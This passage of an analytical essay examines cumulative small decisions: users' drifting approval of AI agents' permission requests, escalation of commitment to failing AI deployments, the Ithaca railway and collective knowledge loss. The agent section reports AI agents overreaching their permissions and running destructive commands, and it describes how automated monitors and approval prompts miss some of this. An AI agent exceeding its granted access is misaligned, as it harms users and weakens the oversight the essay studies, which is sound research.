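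In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and about a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect only tiredness or a deadline.

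*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Wu and colleagues note that approving a routine action quickly can be sensible, but 21% of developers often did so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). This remained true after allowing for how often and how long they had used agents, so telling people about the risks may not be enough.

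Some permission prompts are hard to judge even for an alert user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the consequences clear, with some reports falling into both groups. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often auto-approval ends badly.

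### Three reasons for rising permissions

A user might also grant more access because the agent has earned their trust. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably, and 57% were more willing to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Users could therefore grant more permissions over time because they had granted earlier ones, because they were tired of prompts, or because they had good reason to trust the agent. All three explanations fit the same rise in permissions, but they predict different behavior in other respects.

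| | Compliance with earlier grants | Tiredness with prompts | Justified trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the most access | People who began with a small grant | People who have answered the most prompts | People whose agents have the best records |
| After a week with few prompts | No change | They review requests more closely | No change |
| After the agent makes a costly mistake | Little change | Little change | They withdraw some access |
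| When a dangerous request appears | They approve it more often if they have granted something similar | They approve it more often late in a session | They refuse it |

Researchers could separate the three by randomly varying the size of an agent's first request, the number of prompts and the agent's error rate, and then having every agent request the same broad permission. Companies could also learn something from their ordinary records if these showed how long people looked at each prompt, what the agent got wrong and whether anyone later withdrew a permission.

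So far the evidence is strongest for tiredness, because of the paid testers. Trust plays a part, but it's uncertain how much of it is justified. Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibrated when it matches what an AI system can do. Wu and colleagues found that 28% of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave their agents came from differences between developers, and only 2% from differences between kinds of work, such as testing and security. Calibrated trust should vary more with the kind of work. But many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, so some developers may have had no easy way to match them to the task.

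A good record also justifies less access than it seems to. An agent with a 1.5% chance of causing harm each time it acts would still get through 200 actions without harm about 5% of the time, so a record of 200 harmless actions can't quite rule out such an agent. If the actions were all edits to web pages, the record is even weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a customer database.

### Watching instead of approving

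Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that the share of the agent's steps that users interrupted rose over the same range from about 5% to about 9%.

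Experienced users auto-approve more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which would be unlikely if they had stopped paying attention. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each action and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have changed how they supervise, and their higher rate of auto-approval overstates how much control they have given up.

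The data have other possible explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually comfortable with the agent from the start. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may be people changing the settings to suit a preference they already had.

Watching an agent also works better for correcting misunderstandings than for preventing destructive actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A person can correct a misunderstanding a minute late, but stopping an agent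 after it has deleted data doesn't restore the data. Users also can't intervene when an agent works while they sleep.

### Keeping the total in check

If tiredness is the main cause, the obvious remedy is to ask less often and only about actions that could do real damage. *PegasusAI Studio* lets agents edit files in the user's project folders freely, but always asks before they write elsewhere in the home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general scheme that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Rules allow the harmless actions and block the dangerous ones, and a person decides the rest. Confining an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, also helps. Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a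 sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. A second AI model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands shown to the paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic said then that the check was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Few people seem to do that, so the average user is probably safer. But the change also hands approval decisions to AI for everyone who keeps the default.

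Users who write permission rules in advance may still end up making decisions one at a time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either individual prompts or automated review. People had set most of the rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far. Foreseeing everything an agent might try to do is harder than choosing a percentage of job applications, as a manager might do before the first vacancy.

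Permissions can also outlast their purpose, and setting them to expire limits this. Some coding agents already offer separate approvals for a single action and for a session or longer. If the shop owner's database password had stopped working after a week, the agent could not have used it on the night of the redesign. However, every renewal requires another prompt, and a tired user may approve it without thinking. Expiry therefore suits rarely needed, powerful permissions such as passwords better than everyday ones.

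Expiry and better prompts don't show the user how much access an agent has in total, so somebody has to list everything the agent can do and compare it with what the agent has used lately. This is harder without records, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or checked records of their agents' actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted lasting logs, and one interviewee wanted a single place that showed which permissions were active. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams agree on permissions together instead of leaving them to each developer's habits.

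The shop owner could do a simple version of this on the first of each month by reading the list of permissions and asking whether a new agent should get all of them today. This tests whether the owner still endorses the permissions, and each one now needs a reason to stay instead of staying by default. The owner would probably revoke the database password first, since they granted it for a bug that the agent fixed weeks ago.

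## Failing projects that receive more money

The shop owner gave an agent more access after it had done well, or at least after nothing had gone wrong. An organization can also give more work to an AI system that is doing badly, because it has already spent a lot on the system. This is escalation of commitment, investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested.

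The best-known experiment on giving failing projects more money is reported in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 undergraduates to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some first chose which of its two divisions, consumer or industrial, should receive $10 million. They then saw five years of results and split another $20 million between the divisions as they liked. Half of these students saw that their chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and the rest saw the reverse. Another group made only the second decision, after reading that a different financial officer had made the first.

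Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) after bad results and 46% after good results. Bad results had a weaker effect on students when someone else had made the first choice. Staw concluded that people put in more money to justify their earlier decision to themselves.

### Attachment to one's own choice

Later experiments support only part of this. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used Staw's materials but changed the decisions to ones about advertising or product design. Its 365 participants were business students, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) closely repeated Staw's experiment with 400 people online. The table shows how much of the $20 million went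 to the division that had received the first investment.

| Experiment | Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 original | The participant | $13.0m | $9.2m |
| 1993, average of seven comparisons | The participant | $10.8m | $11.0m |
| 2025 replication | The participant | $8.4m | $11.5m |
| 2025 replication | Somebody else | $7.0m | $9.0m |

In the replication, people moved money away from a division that was doing badly. But they gave a division more if they had picked it themselves, by $1.4 million after bad results and $2.5 million after good ones. The replication therefore supported the claim that people favor their own choices, but not the claim that failure attracts extra money. The 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues also found that responsibility for the first decision strengthens escalation.

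Armstrong and colleagues raise a deeper problem, that the task never showed which division should get the money. Students saw past sales and earnings, but a sound decision depends on what the next dollar would earn, and it might earn more in a struggling division than in a healthy one. So even Staw's original students may not have made a mistake. Most experiments on escalation also use imaginary projects, and *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* found almost none that tested personal responsibility when participants had something real to lose.

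### Theater tickets and an outdated plane

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot get back. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether such costs affect real behavior. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to buy them at the Ohio University Theater's window, randomly charging each person the full price of $15, $13 or $8. Once people had their tickets, the price should not have affected whether they wanted to see a play.

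Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while those with the small and large discounts used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The evidence for the effect is only suggestive, since each group had fewer than 20 people and the larger discount mattered no more than the smaller one. The fading of the effect does fit other research, which finds that the price people paid for something has less influence over time on whether they use it.

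Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect in an imaginary case closer to a decision a company might face. An airline has spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a similar plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. When the airline had not started such a project and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million on one, only 10 of 60 agreed. The result was the same when the proposal was for $10 million.

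They saw no obvious economic reason to finish the plane, but the versions differ in more than the sunk cost. In the first, another $1 million buys a finished $10 million plane. In the others, the airline gets either a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million. A cleaner test would give a different airline the nearly finished plane for nothing and ask whether it would pay for the last tenth. Some of the 41 might have said yes to that too, because a nearly finished plane takes less money to complete, whatever has already been spent on it.

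### When continuing makes sense

A company with a disappointing AI system has to make the same distinction. Suppose it spent $3 million on a system to answer customer complaints and dismissed the team that used to do it. The system costs $1 million a year to run, and its mistakes cost another $1.2 million a year in refunds and lost customers. A human team would cost $1.8 million a year, including its own mistakes, but the company would first have to spend $1 million to recruit and train one. It expects to handle complaints this way for four more years.

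| Cost in millions of dollars | Keep the AI system | Return to people |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent on the system | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rebuilding the team | 0 | 1.0 |
| Four years of running costs and mistakes | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 11.8 | 11.2 |

Returning the work to people saves $0.6 million. If the system had cost $30 million instead of $3 million, the totals for both options would be $27 million higher and the saving would be the same. A manager who refuses to go back because "we can't write off $3 million" is counting a sunk cost.

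The cost of rebuilding the team is different because the company pays it only if it goes back to people. If the company needed the service for two more years, keeping the AI would cost $4.4 million and returning to people would cost $4.6 million, so it should keep the AI even though the dismissed team was better. The two options cost the same at two and a half years, and returning to people is cheaper after that. The rebuilding cost is a sound reason to continue, although the company created it by dismissing the team and could have reduced it by keeping a few experienced people.

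Learning by doing can also justify patience. If staff get better at catching the system's errors, so that the cost of mistakes falls by $0.2 million each year, four years with the AI cost $7.6 million, compared with $8.2 million for going back. The company can check this after a year, since mistakes that still cost $1.2 million would show that staff have not improved.

A decision to wait for a better model is harder to check. Suppose a model that halves the cost of mistakes, making the AI cheaper than people, might arrive in a year. During that year, a company that waits pays $0.4 million more than it would with a human team already in place. If the model arrives, the company has avoided spending $1 million on a team it would no longer want, so it is $0.6 million ahead. If the model doesn't arrive, the company is $0.4 million behind. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the model has more than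 a 40% chance of arriving.

If the model doesn't arrive, the company faces the choice again with three years left. Waiting another year is now worthwhile if the model has just a 25% chance of arriving, because a rebuilt team would have less time to pay for itself. If the model again doesn't arrive, two years remain and rebuilding no longer pays for itself. Each decision to wait was reasonable on those odds, yet the company has kept the worse system permanently, at a cost $0.6 million higher than if it had rebuilt the team at the start.

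### Social Security's phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, developed an AI chatbot to answer calls to its national phone number. According to a *Los Angeles Times* story carried by Magzter, former officials and longtime observers say that the agency tested the bot during the Biden administration and judged it not ready, and that the Trump administration then rolled it out. The story describes a former SSA employee who called with a question about overpayments and got canned answers to other questions until the bot malfunctioned and passed the call to a person.

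By June 2025, news reports had described callers who could not get past the bot to an agent (Government Executive, 2025). The SSA nevertheless planned to extend the bot to its field offices' phone numbers. According to a Senate Finance Committee statement (2025), the SSA was rushing to put an AI tool into the phone systems of 1,200 offices by August. AARP, an organization for older Americans, later made about 25 test calls to the national number. It acknowledged that the test was not scientific, but on some calls the bot could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits.

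It is less clear whether this was escalation of commitment in Staw's sense. The officials who launched the bot had inherited it, so they were not defending their own earlier spending. The plan to extend it to field offices fits better, because by then the same leaders had put the bot on the national line. But they may have believed it was working. The agency's head had advertised much shorter waits for callers, although Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official now at a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that the agency had also moved about 1,000 field office workers to the phones. Much of the criticism comes from political opponents, and the agency's internal reasoning is not public.

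The same agency quickly dropped another use of AI. In April 2025 it announced an algorithm that would check phone claims for fraud and hold each one for three days. According to a letter from senators published by the Senate Finance Committee, the check flagged two claims out of more than 110,000 as potentially fraudulent and slowed the processing of claims by 25%. The senators said the agency dropped the check only after a public outcry.

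A plausible reason for the difference is that anyone could judge the fraud check by two numbers, while the bot had no agreed measure. Senators had to ask the agency which metrics it had used to evaluate the bot, in a list of questions published by Senator Warren's office (2025). According to KFF Health News, the agency's website used to show that most callers waited two hours for an answer, but it no longer gives waiting times.

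### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the best-known example of a reversal. In early 2024 it introduced an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI reported that in its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents and typically got their problem solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

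In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had gone too far. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Siemiatkowski publicly criticized a strategy he had championed himself, whereas Staw's theory would lead one to expect him to defend it.

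Klarna's staffing changed less than its public message. The new program began with two agents and was eventually meant to replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced human agents, not the AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left and was "very much still AI-first". Later that year, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025).

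International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna and Ford among firms whose AI fell short, but it leaves out that Klarna gave AI more work than before while reversing its neglect of human service. In a later interview covered by Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski said that AI answers the easy questions and that human help will become a "VIP experience".

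This may also explain why the first month's figures looked so good. Many customers asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid, and an average dominated by those can hide poor answers to harder ones.

### Bad results in plain view

Escalation differs from melioration because it can happen even when AI is never the better option. In the Harvard game, the tempting button gives the larger payoff on every press, and the harm it does is hard to see. In the invented company, once the team was in place, people would do the work for $0.4 million a year less than the AI system. A manager who followed the better current results would leave the AI system, so melioration would protect against escalation. The remedies also differ. Showing players how each button's payoffs changed helped them in the laboratory games, but Staw's students already had the bad results in front of them.

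Organizations have safeguards that a person with a chatbot usually lacks. When a project uses up its budget, somebody has to ask for more, and a review can give the decision to people who did not start the project. The replication of Staw's experiment gives this some support, since people invested less in a choice somebody else had made. But new decision-makers can have attachments of their own, as the SSA's new leaders may have had to the bot they launched. Reviews can also help only if they take place. In October 2026 the agency's inspector general published two audits on information technology, announced in *Social Security Administration Publishes Six New Audit Reports* (2026). One examined whether the agency had carried out required reviews of its investments, and the other examined how it had discontinued four investments.

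Budgets and reviews can also keep money going to a failing project. A manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may keep funding such a project until it recovers. Armstrong and colleagues note that this can be rational for the manager and bad for the firm. Some people exploit sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to start building new plants before opponents noticed, because by the time they challenged a license there would be too much steel and concrete in the ground to stop construction.

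No experiment seems to have tested escalation in the adoption of AI. In the closest recent work, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) reported two experiments with innovation managers on developing new products. They found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early had different effects on how managers handled the next project. An experiment on AI could give all managers the same disappointing system and the same stated cost of going back, but tell only half of them that they had chosen it. Switching costs could not then explain any difference between the groups.

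The invented company could protect itself more cheaply by setting a limit on the cost of the AI's mistakes before it dismisses the team. Rebuilding the team would cost $0.25 million a year when spread over four years, so returning to people would save money if the AI's mistakes cost more than about $1.05 million a year. The company could write that figure down and ask someone who had no part in buying the system to compare it with the actual cost of mistakes after the first year.

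## The Ithaca railway and choices made by many people

The company with the complaints system could write down a limit because the same managers made every decision about the system. When thousands of people each make a small part of a decision, there may be nobody to set a limit. Alfred Kahn's example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, where he taught economics at Cornell University.

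In the 1950s the train to Ithaca was slow and uncomfortable, and people who could go by car, bus or plane often did. Only the train ran reliably in any weather, but the airline and the bus company took passengers on good days and left the railway to carry them on bad ones. Fares did not cover the cost, and the railway ended passenger service in May 1959, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*. Commuters were dismayed, although they had helped to close the line by travelling in other ways.

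Ithaca's passenger service ended gradually. *Black Diamond, Trumansburg, NY in 1959* (2011), a blog post, reprints a local newspaper's report on the last run of the Black Diamond, once advertised as the handsomest train in the world. It carried a handful of passengers, which one conductor said was about normal. Six trains made their last runs that day, but the Maple Leaf kept running between New York and Buffalo until February 1961.

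### What a ticket does not measure

Each traveler decided how to make one trip, while the railway had to decide whether to run passenger trains at all. No single ticket affected that decision, so travelers had no reason to think about the railway's survival when they chose the bus. Yet each bus ticket added slightly to the case for closing the railway, even though the traveler who bought it assumed the train would still be there next time. Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions, in which many small choices lead to an outcome that people would have voted against if they had faced it as one large choice. He wrote in 1966 that consumers could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

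Charging more in bad weather might not have saved the railway, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people live along the line and the railway loses $120,000 a year. Storms strand one resident in ten each year, and a stranded person would pay up to $100 above the normal fare to get home. Charging all 1,000 of them the full $100 would raise $100,000, which is less than the loss. But suppose every resident would pay $15 a year to be sure of having a train if they needed one. That would raise $150,000, and the service would be worth keeping.

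The $15 is more than the $10 a resident gains from the train in an average year, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. Economists call the value of being able to use something later, even if one never does, its option value. *Accessibility and uncertainty* (Bondemark, Johansson and Kopsch, 2021) explains that Burton Weisbrod introduced the idea in 1964 and set three conditions for it to matter. People must need the service rarely and unpredictably, restarting it must be very expensive or impossible, and it must be hard to store or to restrict to those who pay. Critics objected that option value counts the same benefit twice. In the example they would be right about $10 of the $15, which a careful count of the benefits to stranded passengers would already include. The other $5 exists only because nobody knows in advance who will be stranded.

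Residents may still not pay, because one person's $15 hardly affects the railway's finances, and anyone who keeps it can buy a ticket in the next storm if enough others have paid. A railway could sell memberships and turn away everyone else, but it would have to be willing to refuse non-members during a snowstorm.

### When others make the choice

A person in the Harvard game loses money through their own earlier choices and can do better by changing them. A traveler in Ithaca could judge everything correctly, value the train highly, ride it every week and still lose it. The harm from each bus trip falls almost entirely on other people, so it is an externality, whereas melioration involves an internality. Better information helped players in the laboratory, but a traveler who knew all the railway's accounts would still have had no reason to take the train on a sunny day, so the residents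 needed a way to pay for the railway together.

*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) extended Kahn's idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. Nobody planned this, and Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes. Separate decisions to add one more canal, road or well for Miami damaged the Florida Everglades in the same way.

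In Ithaca, the people who chose the bus were the ones who lost the train, but someone who drains a marsh to build houses makes a profit and may live elsewhere, so they might well vote for it again. Odum wanted stronger government agencies to make the large decisions, though he noted that agencies get caught up in red tape and leave the decisions to lower levels by default.

### Should an empty train keep running?

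One objection is that a railway should close if few people will pay for it. Trains use money and labor that could go to something people want more, and what travelers do is better evidence of what they want than what they say they would pay.

Kahn answered with a test in which each resident asks how much they would pledge each year, perhaps by buying tickets in advance, to keep the service. If that amount was more than they had been spending on tickets, the market had failed to that extent. Kahn said that he would have pledged more than he had been spending.

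The test is sound, but it shows only that fares didn't reflect all of the line's value to residents, not that the line should have stayed open. If the invented railway lost $200,000 a year, closing it would be right even though residents would pledge $150,000 more than they spend. Kahn's evidence was his own introspection, and Odum cited no survey when he stated as a fact that most Ithacans would have preferred to keep the train.

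Later researchers have asked people what they would pay. Bondemark and colleagues report that people in the English countryside put the option value of rail services at 13 to 28 euros a year each. A British survey found a value of 42 euros a year for protecting local buses from cuts. The $15 in the example is near the low end of these figures. Survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, so Bondemark and colleagues looked at Swedish house prices. Among homes that were equally easy to travel from overall, buyers paid more for those served by several kinds of transport than for those that relied more on one. This suggests that people pay for alternatives, though places with several kinds of transport may be attractive for other reasons.

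Travelers may not be solely responsible for the closure. A writer in American Heritage accused American railroad companies of trying for at least a generation to get rid of most of their passenger service. If a railway lets its trains become slow and shabby, its passengers' small decisions not to ride partly result from a large decision the company has already made. The article is a polemic about the whole industry and doesn't prove that this happened in Ithaca. But a company could similarly cut staff on its telephone help line until callers give up, then cite the falling number of calls as a reason to close it.

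Kahn later became a regulator and saw how badly governments can handle such problems. *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010* (Joskow and Noll) reports that the experience strengthened his view that one must weigh the costs of imperfect regulation against those of imperfect markets. *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World* (Kahn, 1979) discusses flights to small, isolated towns, which Congress was willing to subsidize by as much as $100 million a year. Kahn preferred that the government specify the service it wanted and buy it as cheaply as possible, instead of covering the losses of the airlines that already flew there. A government budget then takes the place of the residents' pledge, and somebody has to decide how much the option is worth.

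### Human help and trained beginners

No study seems to have tested Kahn's argument on AI, but his questions apply to things that separate decisions to adopt AI could remove, such as the chance to speak to a person. If customers take their easy questions to a chatbot, the staff get fewer and harder calls, much as the railway was left with the snowy-day passengers. Most callers rarely need a person and can't predict when they will, so Weisbrod's first condition holds. His condition about restarting applies less to a single company, since Klarna began its return to human help with two agents. A company can also advertise that a person will always answer. Callers to Social Security can't take their pension to another agency, so losing human help there would be more like losing Ithaca's train.

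Trained beginners are a harder case, because they take years to replace. Suppose that a trainee costs a firm $30,000 more than their work is worth, and later, as an experienced worker, brings in $100,000 more than they cost. Half of all trainees leave for other firms once trained, so the firm gets back $50,000 on average, gains $20,000 per trainee and keeps hiring. Then AI takes over trainees' routine work, and the net cost of training each one rises to $60,000. The firm would now lose $10,000 per trainee on average, so it stops hiring them and plans to recruit experienced people from elsewhere. Yet each trainee would still gain firms as a whole $40,000. If every firm stops training, there will eventually be no experienced workers to recruit.

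Trainees could restore the hiring by accepting $10,000 less in pay, if they can afford it. If AI becomes good enough to do the experienced worker's job too, the $100,000 may shrink until firms are right to stop training. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a related model by Enrique Ide, in which automating entry-level tasks can reduce long-run growth because beginners no longer pick up unwritten knowledge from experts.

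Researchers disagree about whether AI has already reduced entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The Budget Lab at Yale (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no discernible disruption to the American labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

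Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. The cause of their difficulties is less certain, and skeptics point to higher interest rates and to cuts after the pandemic hiring boom. Both studies also end in 2025, before much of the recent improvement in AI agents. Even a fall clearly caused by AI wouldn't show a tyranny of small decisions, since firms may simply need fewer people. One would also have to show that the firms would prefer an arrangement in which they all trained more people.

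### Knowledge that nobody is paid to maintain

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of a similar loss in shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can take. People who make an effort to learn acquire both, but they benefit directly only from learning about their own situation. Their small contribution to general knowledge helps everyone who comes later. For example, a programmer who solves a rare bug gets a working system, but publishing a clear explanation of the solution mostly helps strangers.

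AI agents offer advice fitted to a person's situation, so people have less reason to make the effort. Each person decides better today, but the community adds less to what it knows. General knowledge needs upkeep because the world changes. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *E* is what the current generation's effort adds to it, and *S* measures how much the world changes between generations, then the next generation inherits

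1 / [*S* + 1/(*X* + *E*)].

With *S* = 0.1, a community must add about 0.11 to keep its stock at 1, but only about 0.026 to keep it at 0.5. So when the stock is small, halving it cuts the necessary effort to roughly a quarter, because rough knowledge loses little when the details change.

A smaller stock also makes learning less rewarding, since knowing your own situation is less useful when you don't understand the subject. When the stock is small, halving it lowers the reward for effort by about 29%. Knowledge then recovers only if the elasticity, which is economists' measure of how strongly people respond, is below 4. With an elasticity of 3, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 3%, and the 29% fall reduces it to 35% of its earlier level. That is more than the 25% the community needs, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort drops to 18%, and knowledge shrinks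 toward zero.

Below that line, more accurate AI advice still lowers the stock of knowledge but never reduces it to zero at any finite level of accuracy. Above it, the community has a tipping point, and more accurate AI raises the amount of knowledge the community needs to avoid collapse. If the AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting point. People's long-run welfare typically rises with AI accuracy at first and then falls, because improving advice that is already good adds little, while the loss of general knowledge hurts more as that knowledge gets scarcer.

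In the model, the remedy is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose. A regulator would suspend the advice until people had rebuilt enough knowledge, then cap its accuracy permanently. The suspension is unnecessary if the community still knows enough, and it can't help a community whose knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point that exists without AI. For very large communities with an elasticity of 5, the best accuracy is five-sixths of the level at which collapse becomes certain, but a regulator would have to aim for that without having measured either number.

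Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and professional networks, look like more practical remedies, and they always improve welfare in the model. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the institute that published the model, adds that professions with mandatory training are safer. Medical students have to study even if AI makes the effort seem pointless, so AI can erode the profession's knowledge without eliminating it.

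### How likely is a collapse?

The frightening result depends on the assumption that advice about a person's situation is worthless without general knowledge. This is reasonable when a doctor has to interpret the advice. It is much less reasonable when an agent invests a customer's savings by itself, because the customer may do well without understanding bonds.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also argues that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the possibility of collapse depends, that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that limiting AI's accuracy is politically unrealistic. It also disputes the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension where AI makes its own discoveries. Knowledge then never falls to zero, though better AI advice still reduces it.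 They expect such discoveries mainly in fields where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics, AI systems have already proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model makes one choice about effort and never overlaps with the next, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change the results about stability. Older people who pass on what they know would certainly slow the decline. It is less clear whether they could prevent it, because people who learned little when young will have less to teach when old.

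The evidence so far concerns public sharing. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study that found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines fit the first step of the model, in which people contribute less. They don't show that programmers collectively know less, since some of the missing questions may already have been answered.

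The choice may not look like a mistake to the person making it. The learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model gave up a skill they might have wanted, but a programmer who stops writing public answers loses almost nothing unless thousands of others stop too.

### Two school districts decide

Students' use of AI usually builds up one assignment at a time. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States instead made decisions about students' overall use. New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

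A student who writes essays without AI may get lower grades than classmates who use it, and so may feel forced to use it even if the whole class would prefer to do without it. A common rule against using AI removes that pressure in class, which one student can't do alone. It also gives teachers a reason to keep assignments and methods that work without AI, which they might otherwise drop one by one and find hard to rebuild.

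The rule can't control what students do at home on their own phones, and it leaves open whether they should use no AI at all. A total ban would exclude both the unrestricted chatbot that did the harm in the Turkish high-school trial and the tutor that gave hints. Younger children may need different rules, and New York's ban stops at middle school, but the trial tested only high-school students.

An explicit decision also differs from the vote Kahn had in mind. Officials made the choice for the students, who might not endorse it, and parents in the district probably disagree about it. To find out how much AI use families would approve of, a district would have to let some schools try limited uses, such as tutors that give only hints, and show parents and older students the results next to those from schools without AI. Los Angeles could decide now which results would end its moratorium.

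## Telling a trap from useful specialization

Los Angeles has to find out which uses of AI hold students back and which only free their time for other things. Anyone who looks for the first time at how much they delegate to AI faces the same question. No single answer fits all nine cases, because the harm arises in different ways and some cases may involve none.

| Case | Is there a mistake, and whose? | Does the cost depend on the rate of use? | Can people reverse it? | Does anyone regret it? |
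|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money machine | Yes, the player's, though it is hard to avoid | Yes, over the last ten or so choices | Yes, within a few dozen presses | Not measured |
| Addiction | Disputed; if so, the user's | Yes | Usually, since most people quit | Often; 70% of American smokers wanted to stop |
| Satellite navigation | Rarely, for ordinary commuters | Slightly | Probably, for knowledge of places | Not measured |
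| AI-assisted work | Possibly, the worker's or a manager's | Yes in the models; trials fit this | Unknown | Not measured |
| Paired gambles | Yes, the chooser's | No, on the combination | Only before the draw | Not measured, but all 86 people who saw the totals chose the better pair |
| Self-torturer | Disputed; if so, hers, over the whole series | No, on the number of steps | No | Yes, by the design of the example |
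| Agent permissions | Often, the user's | No, on how much access stays open | Access yes, damage often not | Not measured |
| Failing projects | Sometimes, the manager's | No | Yes, at the cost of rebuilding | Sometimes, as at Klarna |
| Ithaca railway | No individual traveler's | Yes, on everybody's use together | Hardly | Yes, the commuters |

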